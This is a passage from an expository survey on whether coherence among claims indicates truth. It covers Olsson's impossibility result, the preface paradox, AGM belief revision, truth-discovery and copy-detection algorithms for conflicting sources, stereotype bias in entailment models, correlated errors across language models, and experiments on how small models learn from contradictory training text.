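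In *The Impossibility of Coherence*, Olsson (2005) proved a similar result for the simplest case, in which two witnesses say exactly the same thing. In his model each witness is either fully reliable or guessing, and nobody knows which. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, of whom one has red hair and four wear glasses. A guessing witness describes a suspect chosen at random.

| Chance that each witness is reliable | Both say the culprit has red hair | Both say the culprit wears glasses |
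|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 52% |
| 50% | 93% | 89% |

The percentages in the last two columns are the probabilities that the witnesses are right. Agreement on red hair is a more striking coincidence than agreement on glasses, but red hair is also less probable to begin with. Whether the coincidence outweighs this depends on how likely the witnesses are to be reliable. Shogenji's measure gives the agreement on red hair a score of 10 and the agreement on glasses 2.5, so it ranks red hair higher even when the witnesses are poor and red hair remains the less probable claim. Olsson proved that every measure that distinguishes among such cases of perfect agreement fails in this way for some level of reliability.

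A measure can escape the theorem by giving every case of perfect agreement the same score. One such measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. Olsson had already found a different problem with it. Suppose that in one case two people say a die came up one, and in another 99 people say it came up one and a hundredth says it was one or two. The measure gives the two people the higher score because they agree perfectly, although the hundred people provide much better evidence.

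### Replies to the impossibility results

In these comparisons, Olsson keeps the witnesses' reliability fixed but lets the prior probability of their claim vary, while Bovens and Hartmann fix both. Igor Douven, Wouter Meijs, Jonah Schupbach and Huemer have all questioned the choice of what to hold fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this objection the most promising way to resist the theorems, but warns that holding enough things fixed will make coherence a sign of truth by definition.

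Others accept the theorems but think coherence is still useful. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one, on almost all the well-known measures of coherence. That supports using coherence as a rule of thumb, at least where real cases resemble the simulated ones. Incoherence is also still a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs.

The theorems imply that no score calculated from the claims alone can always rank sets of claims by how likely they are to be true. Such a ranking also requires information about the sources, which some algorithms try to estimate from how often the sources agree. Agreement can still be evidence, since agreement among independent and fairly reliable witnesses raised the probability that their claims were true in every example above.

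### When it is reasonable to be inconsistent

On BonJour's theory, a justified set of beliefs can't contain contradictions. The preface paradox, which the logician David Makinson described in 1965, suggests that this requirement is too strict. A writer believes every claim in her long book, but says in the preface that the book no doubt contains mistakes. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, but they can't all be true, because if every claim in the book is true, the preface is wrong.

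Suppose a book makes 100 claims and its author is 99 percent sure of each. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the claims are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the book probably contains at least one mistake. With 500 claims the chance falls to 0.7 percent, and the author should be at least as sure of a preface saying that the book contains a mistake as of any claim in the book.

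This figure depends heavily on the claims being independent. If all 100 came from one source that was either entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance that they were all true would be 99 percent. The book would be less likely to contain a mistake, but if it did, every claim in it would be false.

Making the author consistent would cost her information, whichever way she did it:

- She could drop the preface. She would then be committed to an error-free book, which has only a 37 percent chance of being true.
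- She could drop one claim and keep the preface. But if the other 99 claims are true and the book contains a mistake, the mistake must be in the claim she dropped. Logic would then commit her to denying a claim that is 99 percent likely to be true.
- She could cut claims until the book was probably free of error. To have a 90 percent chance of that, she could keep only 10 of the 100. She would expect about 89 of the 90 deleted claims to be true.

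As Merricks observes, a good way to avoid all false beliefs is to believe almost nothing. Cleaning a corpus involves the same trade-off. If a program deletes both statements in every contradictory pair, and one of each pair is true, it removes a true statement for every false one.

One way to avoid the paradox is to replace plain belief with degrees of belief. If the author has a credence of 0.99 in each claim and 0.63 in the statement that at least one is false, her credences obey the laws of probability, so the dominance theorem gives her no reason to change them. The paradox arises only when she has to mark each statement as true or false, as the solvers that repair a model's answers do. Some philosophers keep plain belief but reject the rule that a person who believes each of several claims must also believe that they are all true.

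### What logic says about restoring consistency

Sometimes a person does need a consistent set of beliefs, for example to write a reference book. The standard logical theory of how to change one's mind is AGM, which takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of statements that includes everything that follows from them. When new information arrives, the revised set must obey several rules, including these:

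- It contains the new information.
- It is consistent, unless the new information contradicts itself.
- If the new information doesn't conflict with the old beliefs, the person keeps all of them.

If a new belief conflicts with old ones, the person must first give up enough of the old ones to remove the conflict, and there are usually several ways to do this. Suppose a reader believes that Lúcio Costa was born in February 1902 and that an event took place in 1936, then learns that he was 29 at the time. AGM's rules allow her to give up either the birth date or the year of the event. To choose, she needs to rank her beliefs by how reluctant she is to give them up, and AGM doesn't specify which ranking is right.

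The rules also give priority to the newest statement. The reader has to accept that Costa was 29 because she learned it last, even though it is probably false. If she had learned his birth date last, she would have had to keep that instead. The same three statements can therefore lead to different beliefs depending on their order, which has nothing to do with which are true. Later theories let a person reject new information, but they also require a way to judge how credible it is.

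AGM has no good way to represent the preface writer's beliefs, which contradict each other. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a set that includes all the consequences of her beliefs would contain every statement.

Nicholas Rescher's 1973 method for choosing among conflicting claims has the same gap as AGM. It finds each consistent group of claims to which no other claim can be added without a conflict, then accepts the most plausible group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rescher's notion of plausibility has no obvious connection with mutual support. Paul Thagard's theory, which is close to weighted MaxSAT, accepts and rejects claims so as to satisfy as many constraints among them as possible. Thagard fills the gap by giving observation reports some acceptability of their own, so his theory isn't purely coherentist either.

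## Weighing sources that disagree or share a bias

A program can try to resolve a conflict between claims by looking at who makes each one. Search engines, chatbots that read web pages, and companies that merge databases all need a way to choose between sources that disagree.

### Majority voting

The simplest method is to count votes. Suppose five sources answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right about 84 percent of the time, and with 25 such sources, about 98 percent. This result, known as Condorcet's jury theorem, fails if the sources copy one another or if most of them are biased toward the wrong answer.

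| Sources | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Five independent sources, each right 70% of the time | 84% |
| The same, but three of them always give one copied answer | 70% |
| Five independent sources, each right 40% of the time | 32% |
| 25 independent sources, each right 40% of the time | 15% |

In the second row, the three copies always form a majority, so the other two sources never affect the result. The last two rows describe a slanted question, where propaganda or a common prejudice misleads most sources. Consulting more sources then makes the majority less reliable.

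Voting can find the right answer even when each source is usually wrong, as long as the sources make different errors. If five independent sources each have a 40 percent chance of giving someone's correct birth year, and the wrong answers all differ, the correct year wins at least 66 percent of the time, because two matching answers are enough. According to *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009), the condition for voting to work is that each source is more likely to report the true value than any particular false one. A shared bias breaks this condition by concentrating the errors on one answer.

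### Estimating reliability and truth together

More reliable sources should count for more, but it is hard to measure reliability without already knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a method for medical records, where several observers may record different answers for one patient. It estimates each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the patient's true answer. Yin, Han and Yu (2008), in *Truth Discovery with Multiple Conflicting Information Providers on the Web*, took up the same problem for websites with a program called TruthFinder. The general approach is known as truth discovery.

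A simple version has four steps:

1. Give every source the same reliability.
2. For each question, add up the reliability of the sources behind each answer, and pick the answer with the highest total.
3. Set each source's reliability to the share of its answers that match the picks, leaving out any ties.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the picks stop changing.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava give an example in which five sources list the employers of five computer scientists, and only source 1 is right about every scientist.

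| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
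| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

With only the first three sources, the method ends up with the correct answer for all five researchers. The first round of voting settles every researcher except Carey, for whom each source gives a different answer. On the other four, source 1 matches the winning answer every time, source 2 three times and source 3 twice. Source 1 therefore has the most weight in the next round, which breaks the tie in favor of UC Irvine.

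Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, and source 5 introduced an error of its own. When the method includes them, the three related sources outvote the other two on DeWitt, Carey and Halevy. Step 3 then rewards them for agreeing with the picks that they themselves decided:

| | Estimated reliability, sources 1–3 only | Estimated reliability, all five sources | True reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
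| Source 1 | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Source 2 | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Source 3 | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| Source 4 | – | 100% | 40% |
| Source 5 | – | 80% | 20% |

Wisconsin beat Microsoft Research by 3 to 2 in the first round and wins by 2.8 to 0.6 after reweighting, which makes the mistake look more certain. The program now gives high weight to the sources that are wrong most often and low weight to the only one that is always right. It would do the same if sources 3, 4 and 5 had never copied anything but shared a bias that led them to the same wrong answers.

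Real systems use more careful arithmetic. In one of the models in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, a source with accuracy A gets a weight of

ln(nA / (1 − A)),

where n is the number of possible false answers. If there are 10, a source with an accuracy of 0.9 gets a weight of 4.5, about twice the 2.3 of a source with an accuracy of 0.5. But better weights don't solve the problem. According to Dong and colleagues, TruthFinder also accepts everything source 3 says in this example, although it includes a correction meant to allow for related sources.

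### Detecting copies through shared errors

Two good sources often agree because both are right, so agreement on true answers is weak evidence that one copied the other. Agreement on a false answer is much stronger evidence, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) explains this idea, and Dong and colleagues turned it into a calculation.

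Suppose each source is wrong 20 percent of the time, each question has 100 possible false answers, and a copier copies 80 percent of its answers. Two independent sources would give the same false answer with probability 0.2²/100, or 0.0004. If one copies from the other, the probability is about 0.16. Each shared false answer therefore multiplies the odds that one source copied the other by about 400. A shared true answer multiplies those odds by only 1.2, and a disagreement multiplies them by 0.2.

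If two bookstores give the same correct author lists for nine books and the same wrong list for a tenth, the probability of copying rises from an assumed 20 percent, before looking at the lists, to 99.8 percent. If they agree on the nine but differ on the tenth, it stays at about 20 percent.

The calculation requires knowing which answers are false, so the program alternates between estimating copying and estimating truth, much as truth discovery alternates between reliability and truth. For the table of researchers, it first calculates a probability of 0.87 that sources 1 and 2 are related, because they agree on three answers. Once it classifies those answers as true, the probability falls to 0.18, while the probabilities for sources 3, 4 and 5 remain high. Giving copied votes less weight produces the right employer for everyone but Carey. When the program also estimates the accuracy of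 each source, it gets Carey right too.

The researchers tested this on 24,364 listings of computer science books from 877 online bookstores. They compared each method's lists of authors with the covers of 100 randomly chosen books:

| Method | Correct lists |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Weights for accuracy only | 79% |
| TruthFinder | 83% |
| Copy detection only | 83% |
| Copy detection and weights for accuracy | 87% |
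| The same, treating similar lists as partial agreement | 89% |

The last two methods differ by only two books, which could easily be chance. The improvement over voting is better supported. The team looked up all 143 books on which voting and the 87 percent method disagreed, and found that voting was right on 15 of them and the 87 percent method on 119. Popularity was a poor guide to quality, since a vote among only the ten stores that others seemed to copy most got 58 percent of the lists right.

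According to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), copy detection works less well when the copied source is accurate, because there are few shared errors. It can also miss a widespread falsehood. If the program treats the bookstores' shared wrong list as correct, the estimated probability that they copied drops from 99.8 to about 61 percent. Sources that share a bias may repeatedly give the same false answer without copying. A program might treat them as copies and reduce their weight, which would help, but only if it had already identified their answers as false.

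### Scoring websites by their facts

A program that gathers facts from the web can also introduce errors. Given a page that calls someone "the president of" a company, it might record the company as that person's country. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) describes a system built at Google that tries to separate errors on a page from errors made by these programs, called extractors.

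In their example, five extractors read eight pages that might mention Barack Obama's nationality. Four pages give it as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Counting every extraction as a vote produces a 12 to 12 tie, because two bad extractors often report "Kenya" when the page doesn't state that. The system estimates in turn what each page actually states, which facts are true, how accurate each site is and how good each extractor is. An extractor that often disagrees with the others about the same page gets less weight, and its errors aren't counted against the site's accuracy.

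The team applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and used the results to score 119 million web pages. They then examined 100 sites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on the links to it. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 percent by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. Measuring factual accuracy therefore seems to add information that popularity doesn't provide.

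The system doesn't check for copying between sites, because existing methods couldn't handle billions of pages. It is therefore vulnerable to the problem shown in the table of researchers. Many of the failures in the manual check had a different cause. Twelve of the 100 high-scoring sites contained mostly trivial facts, such as that a film on a site about Hindi films is in Hindi, and a site can score highly on such facts because they are unlikely to be wrong.

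### Bias without false statements

Dong and colleagues define a site's accuracy as the probability that a fact it states is correct. They deliberately don't penalize a site for stating few facts. This is reasonable for a measure of accuracy, but a source can leave out every inconvenient fact and still get a perfect score.

Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries in a year, and immigrants commit 100 of them. A newspaper reports 50 burglaries, 40 of them by immigrants. Every report is true, but a reader who relied on the paper would think that immigrants commit 80 percent of burglaries, when they commit 10 percent. The reports don't contradict each other or any other true account. Adding four more newspapers that select stories in the same way and taking a majority vote wouldn't help, because the papers would confirm one another's reports.

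A consistency check could expose the bias only if one source stated the false conclusion, for example in an editorial claiming that most burglars are immigrants, and another gave the overall figures. A language model trained on the reports might pick up the conclusion even if no source states it, because it learns which words tend to occur together.

Historical records can be one-sided simply because only one side's texts survive. No Carthaginian history of the wars with Rome survives, so historians depend mainly on Greek and Roman writers. Comparing these writers, who sometimes contradict one another, can correct some errors about dates or the size of armies, but it can't recover what the Carthaginians would have said about why they fought.

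### What a dissenting source can reveal

A single source that disagrees with the others can expose an error they all share, as the one new measurement does in the example of the mountain's height.

The weight a dissenting source deserves depends on whether the other sources are independent. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and each independent report multiplies the odds by four if it supports the claim or divides them by four if it denies it. Four newspapers report the claim and a fifth denies it. If all five did their own reporting, the odds in favor of the claim are 4⁴ to 4, or 64 to 1. If the first four reprinted one news agency's story, they count as one report, and the odds are even.

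Dong and colleagues tested how well their method resists sources that agree on a false answer. They simulated 25 honest sources, only five of them independent, and added dishonest ones to see how many it took for the false answer to win. Even 1,000 dishonest sources failed to overturn one true answer when all but one were exact copies. But six were enough if the copiers invented half of their answers, because they then looked independent. Four were enough if the source they copied was right about everything else.

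The researchers point out that this can also help, since a few independent sources can correct an error that more accurate sources make. The program can't tell whether a small group that disagrees with everyone else on one question consists of careful investigators or of liars who are honest about everything else. Such liars resemble a newspaper that is dependable on sports and the weather but slanted on immigration. Judging a source's reliability separately for each subject would help, if there were enough known answers on each.

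A source that disagrees with the others can also report facts they left out. But such a fact usually doesn't contradict anything, so a program that looks only for contradictions will ignore it. To find the omission, the program also has to compare which facts each source covers.

### Training against stereotypes

Stereotypes are a shared bias that often appears in text as word associations rather than explicit claims. If "nurse" appears near "she" more often than near "he", a model may link nurses with women. Some researchers hoped that training on natural language inference would weaken such links. "The person is a nurse" neither entails nor contradicts "the person is a woman", so a model that had learned this should treat both genders alike.

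Luo and Glass (2023), in *Logic Against Bias*, compared models that judge how similar two sentences are with models trained on the entailment corpus MultiNLI. One of their tests, StereoSet, offers three sentences to go with a given one: a stereotype, its opposite and something unrelated. An ideal model always prefers a related sentence and picks the stereotype half the time. If r is the percentage of related choices and s is the percentage of stereotypes, the score is

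r × min(s, 100 − s) / 50.

A model with r = 90 and s = 60 scores 72. On the sentence-pair part of the test, the best similarity model scored 76 and the entailment models scored 93 to 95. On a separate test of links between gender and professions, the best similarity model scored 59 and the best entailment model scored 95.

Much of the difference comes from scoring the entailment models only by their labels, "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". After a sentence about a nurse, a model might give "the person is a woman" a slightly higher entailment score than "the person is a man" but label both neutral, which hides the preference. When Luo and Glass used the underlying entailment scores, the advantage shrank. On StereoSet's fill-in-the-blank questions, where a fairness score of 100 means no preference for or against stereotypes, the entailment model based on RoBERTa scored 92 by its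 labels but only 78 by its entailment scores. Two similarity models based on RoBERTa scored 75 and 83. Using labels may be a sensible way to get fairer decisions, but it doesn't show that the model has lost the association.

Earlier work had found stereotypes in entailment models. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2021) reports that changing only the gender in a hypothesis could change a model's verdict in line with job stereotypes. Adding training examples that balanced the genders reduced this bias in BERT, but only slightly in RoBERTa and BART. *MABEL* (2022) trained a model to treat entailment pairs and gender-swapped copies of them alike. In both cases, the researchers supplied the rule that gender shouldn't matter, so the correction didn't come from logic alone.

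Felkner, Lim and May (2025) give more reason for doubt in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*. They trained nine models on MultiNLI and tested them on stereotypes that LGBTQ+ people had reported, such as that transgender people are "overly sensitive". The unbiased answer was always "neutral". They counted how often a model found the stereotype more strongly entailed for the targeted group than for a comparison group. A score of 50 percent would mean no overall lean, and the models scored between 51 and 73 percent.

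These scores are hard to interpret because the researchers tried eight ways of calculating them, and most agreed poorly with one another. They also agreed poorly with an older measure based on word probabilities. After extra training on news about LGBTQ+ people, one version of BERT improved from 71 to 59 on the older measure but worsened from 63 to 80 on the entailment measure. The models in this study and in Luo and Glass's are small and old by current standards.

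More recent studies have tested whether step-by-step reasoning reduces stereotyping. *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) found that training weaker models on a stronger model's reasoning made them give fewer stereotyped answers, although none of the training was about fairness. But reasoning can also contain stereotypes. In *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025), removing stereotyped steps from a model's reasoning raised accuracy by 10 to 72 percentage points across four groups of questions. The researchers had grouped these questions by which models failed on them, so the gains would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

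*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning greatly reduced bias in GPT and Claude models but made no significant difference in Gemini and Llama models. It had the largest effect on associations between race and guilt and almost none on associations with skin tone. The paper suggests that this is because people widely recognize the link between race and guilt as a harmful stereotype, while words such as "dark" and "light" have other meanings. If so, reasoning may mainly reduce biases that a model has already learned to recognize in training.

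Entailment training also can't settle factual questions about groups. Logic shows that being a nurse doesn't entail being a woman, but finding out what share of nurses are women requires counting them.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

A chatbot that reads conflicting documents usually has no explicit step for estimating how reliable each one is or whether one copied another. In the multilingual experiment on conflicting texts, models tended to give one answer and leave out the other. When that happens, the user can't tell whether the model followed the majority, the better source or what it already believed. If it relied on its own beliefs, it would tend to prefer documents that share its errors.

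Asking several models and taking a vote seems like a natural safeguard. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different the models' mistakes really are. They looked at questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often the wrong answers matched:

| Test | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
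|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but accurate models with no known connection also made more similar mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced a link. According to Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

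Random guessing is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others to people as well as models. Errors in the answer keys could also explain part of the pattern, because strong models may agree on the right answer and all get marked wrong. The results don't conflict with the earlier finding that one model repeated only 9.6 percent of another's consistent errors. That figure includes questions the first model got right, while Kim's team counted only questions that both models got wrong and that offered a fixed set of answers.

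Shared mistakes limit how accurate a majority vote can be. If three models are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. But if all three give the same wrong answer to 15 percent of questions, the majority can't be right more than 85 percent of the time.

Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used a judge model's answers in place of the answer key. The judge marked wrong answers as correct when it made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

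The team also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants for one type of job. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen at random, the figure would have been about 0.3 percent. Some agreement is desirable because some applicants are unsuitable. But if the models misjudge an applicant for a shared reason, another employer's model may not correct the mistake.

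Errors may be more alike or less alike among models newer than those in the study. Newer models are more accurate, and in this study more accurate models tended to make more similar errors. Developers also often train models on text written by other models, which could spread mistakes from one to another.

### Bringing in outside information

Correcting a bias that every source shares takes information from outside.

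One option is to check a few answers directly and use them to grade the sources. In the table of researchers, somebody could ask DeWitt and Halevy where they work. Their replies would show that sources 3, 4 and 5 contain the same two mistakes, so the three probably have a common origin. If we count them as one source, the simple truth discovery method gets all five employers right, including Carey's, which nobody checked.

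In the Knowledge-Based Trust experiments, separating the errors of sites from those of the programs that extract facts from them reduced the average squared error of the estimates from 0.131 to 0.105. Starting from reliability scores based on the curated database Freebase reduced it further, to 0.054. The researchers also used Freebase to decide which estimates were right, so the gain may be smaller on facts outside it, and any bias in Freebase would go unnoticed.

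The checked answers also need to be numerous and representative. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) found that having the right answers for only a small part of the data can bias comparisons between truth discovery methods. With 100 randomly chosen items, an estimated accuracy of 70 percent has a margin of error of about 9 points. Accuracy on items chosen because they are easy to check may differ from accuracy on disputed ones. When a language model grades answers, Kim and colleagues recommend measuring its errors against known answers separately for each model it grades.

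An audit for omissions has to start from a list of cases that the source didn't choose. To test the newspaper's coverage of burglary, an auditor could draw 200 cases at random from police records and check which ones the paper covered. But police records also leave out burglaries that nobody reported to the police, and the suspects they name depend partly on where officers look. A household survey could find some of the unreported burglaries, though it would rarely reveal who committed them.

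A new measurement is often the best way to correct a factual error that sources share, because it doesn't depend on what they said. It should use a different method where possible, since the same faulty instrument would give the old figure again and seem to confirm it.

Records of where each claim came from make it easier to recognize such false confirmation. If the books that gave the mountain's height had named the survey behind their figures, a program could have counted all the copies as one source without inferring the copying from shared errors. For a language model's training text, the equivalent would be to keep each document's author, date and cited sources attached to its claims. Some of this information is permanently lost once a website copies a text without credit, so it is easiest to record when someone first publishes the claim.

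## What models learn from contradictory training text, and whether a model can clean it

Experiments with small models suggest that training on contradictory text slightly favors true claims when the errors are scattered, but usually not when the errors follow a consistent rule. This matters because contradictions in the training text would do little harm if training led a language model to favor true claims.

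### Problems solved once correctly and once wrongly

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 math problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so both kinds were equally common.

One problem was to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which equals 2x + 15. In one version of the training text, the wrong solutions contained random slips, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In another version, all wrong solutions to a given type of problem applied the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which would give 2x + 5 here.

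Krestnikov then measured how much probability the trained model gave to the correct solution:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(all possible wrong solutions)).

The wrong solutions include every error that the program generating the text could have made, an average of 12 per problem. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50 percent.

| Model size (parameters) | Share with random errors | Share with one false rule |
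|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the largest of these models assigned the correct solution a probability 9 points above the neutral value. Small models assign some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in the text, so their low scores don't mean that they preferred errors. In a related test with no wrong solutions in training, the smallest model assigned the correct solution a probability of only 64 percent, compared with 99.7 percent for the largest. On a second collection, where each problem came with either a correct or a wrong solution, the preference for correct solutions appeared at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4 percent at 86 million.

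With one false rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any model size. The scores were slightly below 50 percent because the false solutions were a little shorter, and models assign more probability to shorter texts. Among solutions of equal length, the largest model scored 49.3 percent.

The same thing happened with ordinary prose. Krestnikov took paragraphs from Wikipedia and replaced names in half of the training text, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". The models assigned a higher probability to the true version of a new paragraph 46 to 49 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

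### Why comparing two answers exaggerates the effect

Researchers usually test whether a model favors correct answers by comparing the probabilities it assigns to one correct answer and one wrong answer. This is misleading when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 50 percent to the correct solution and 5 percent to each of ten wrong ones. The correct solution wins every comparison by ten to one, even though the wrong solutions have a combined probability of 50 percent.

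Krestnikov measured the 86-million-parameter model in three ways:

| Measure | Score | Points above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution against all possible errors | 59.0% | 9.0 |
| Correct solution against the one error in the text | 77.6% | 27.6 |
| Share of pairs in which the correct solution wins | 87.4% | 37.4 |

The two pairwise measures make the preference look three to four times as large as it is.

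This problem invalidated the main argument of the paper's first version, that models favor truth because it is easier to compress. A correct rule covers many cases, while unrelated errors have to be memorized one at a time. To test this, Krestnikov had varied the number of false rules in the training text. The correct solution won 47 percent of pairs with one false rule, 79 percent with two and 90 percent with ten. But its share of the total probability was 47.9 percent with one rule, 47.8 percent with two and 38.7 percent with ten, so it won more pairs only because the extra rules split the wrong answers' probability among more alternatives.

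Krestnikov has withdrawn the claims that more complicated false systems do worse against the truth, that consistent errors score below chance, and that the preference for truth appears at every model size. The title still mentions compression, but the paper now presents it as a possible interpretation of the results, not something the experiments measured.

### Errors that are common or predictable

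A consistent false rule doesn't need to be more frequent than the truth to hold its own, but frequency helps it a lot. Krestnikov varied the proportions for the smallest model:

| Training solutions that follow the false rule | Pairs in which the model prefers the false answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 53% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 80% | 90% |

These comparisons are fair because the rule allows only one wrong answer per problem.

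Models learn scattered errors much less readily. When the text contained four different random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model still assigned 36 percent of the probability to the correct solution (31 percent among solutions of equal length), compared with a neutral value of 20 percent.

A further experiment, with models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, tested whether predictability makes the difference. Both versions of the training text used the same list of possible wrong answers. In the random version, any error on the list could appear. In the learnable version, the last digit of a number in the problem determined the error, so a model could learn to predict it.

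| Wrong answers in training | Correct answer's share, across five model sizes |
|---|---|
| Random | 54.5–56.8% |
| One false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| Learnable from a digit in the problem | 43.1–44.7% |

When compared with only the error that the digit pointed to, the correct answer's share was still 64 to 72 percent, so it would be wrong to conclude that these models preferred the learnable errors. The correct answer's share of the whole list may have been low because the models were less sure of it, and the saved results can't rule this out. The random and learnable versions also used different problems.

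The correct answer did beat one false rule, which added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in each solution and left the later steps alone. It scored 55.6 percent against that rule at 86 million parameters and 62.6 percent at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no measured explanation. In another test, adding steps that checked the false results against other kinds of problems helped the correct answers win 61 to 71 percent of pairs. Only the less reliable pairwise measure is available for that test. Both results suggest that a false rule may become weaker when it conflicts with the text around it, which would support using consistency as a guide to truth.

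The models are very small by current standards, nearly all the evidence comes from school mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. The preference for truth may also depend on a model's design, since a 413-million-parameter model of an older type scored only 51.2 percent. Still, the pattern matches voting among sources, where shared errors do more harm than scattered ones.

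### How a model could learn to represent truth

Probes can often separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that a model trained only to predict text may develop this signal because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to go on to write that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore predict the second one better.

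They tested the idea on very simple networks. Each training example had two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Either both attributes were correct or both were chosen at random. In one experiment, 99 percent of the examples were correct, and learning took place in two stages:

1. Within about 1,000 batches of examples, the network memorized the correct attributes. It then predicted the correct second attribute even when the first one was wrong.
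2. After about 7,500 batches, its activations for true and false examples became separable by a flat boundary (a "linear" encoding). At about the same time, it became less confident in the memorized answer after a false first statement.

The network seems to do this by comparing the attribute it expected with the one it read. If they match, parts of the two signals cancel, leaving a shorter activation vector. The next step scales every vector to the same length, which magnifies what is left and makes the prediction more confident. If they don't match, less cancels and the prediction stays uncertain.

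In this setting, the most that a network can gain by tracking truth is

H = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits per prediction, where ρ is the share of true examples and the number of possible attributes is very large. The gain is 1 bit when half the examples are true and about 0.08 bits when 99 percent are, which may be why the encoding appears later in cleaner data.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and his coauthors used about 71,000 labeled events from news articles, of which 2.1 percent were labeled "certain-false". Two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. But the label means that the article presents the event as not having happened, so the result shows that denials cluster, not that false claims do.

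A test on Llama 3 8B fits the theory better. The model gave the correct answer to a factual prompt about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. Pushing its activations in the direction that separates true from false statements tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences.

None of this gives a model a way to check facts independently of its training text. In the simple networks, the "true" attribute is the one that usually follows a subject in that text, so the same process would presumably mark a widely repeated error as true.

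### What is true, what sounds true and what looks respectable

More training doesn't steadily make a model better at telling what is true. Wen's team found that partly trained models switch between what is true and what sounds true, and saw similar swings in other skills. In one test, the answers to the example problems were 1, 2 and 3, and the model had to solve the next problem rather than continue the sequence with 4. The 32-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 got 81 percent right after 2.17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training, none right after 2.19 trillion and 82 percent after 2.21 trillion.

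Wen and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. A single training step barely changed the results, and averaging five saved versions of the model reduced the swings but didn't remove them. The researchers suspect that general methods and shallow shortcuts compete for limited space in the model, and that the most recent training text affects which ones the model uses. Larger models are less prone to the shortcuts, but they show the same swings on harder tasks. A good score on ordinary questions could hide the problem, so anyone who uses a model to judge claims should test it on statements that are true but sound false.

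Models also respond to how a text is written. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 fictional people. When a newspaper-style text disagreed with one written like a novel, the model favored the newspaper version 64 percent of the time. It favored newspaper style over social media style 61 percent of the time, and good spelling over bad spelling 60 percent. It did not consistently favor either newspaper or scientific report style over the other.

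The researchers then added neutral texts that supported one side or the other. The preference disappeared when these texts supported the newspapers and novels equally, and reversed when nine out of ten supported the novels. The model seems to use style as a sign of how well a text agrees with the rest of the corpus. This is reasonable if careful writers are usually right, but it also makes the model more likely to favor propaganda printed in a well-edited newspaper.

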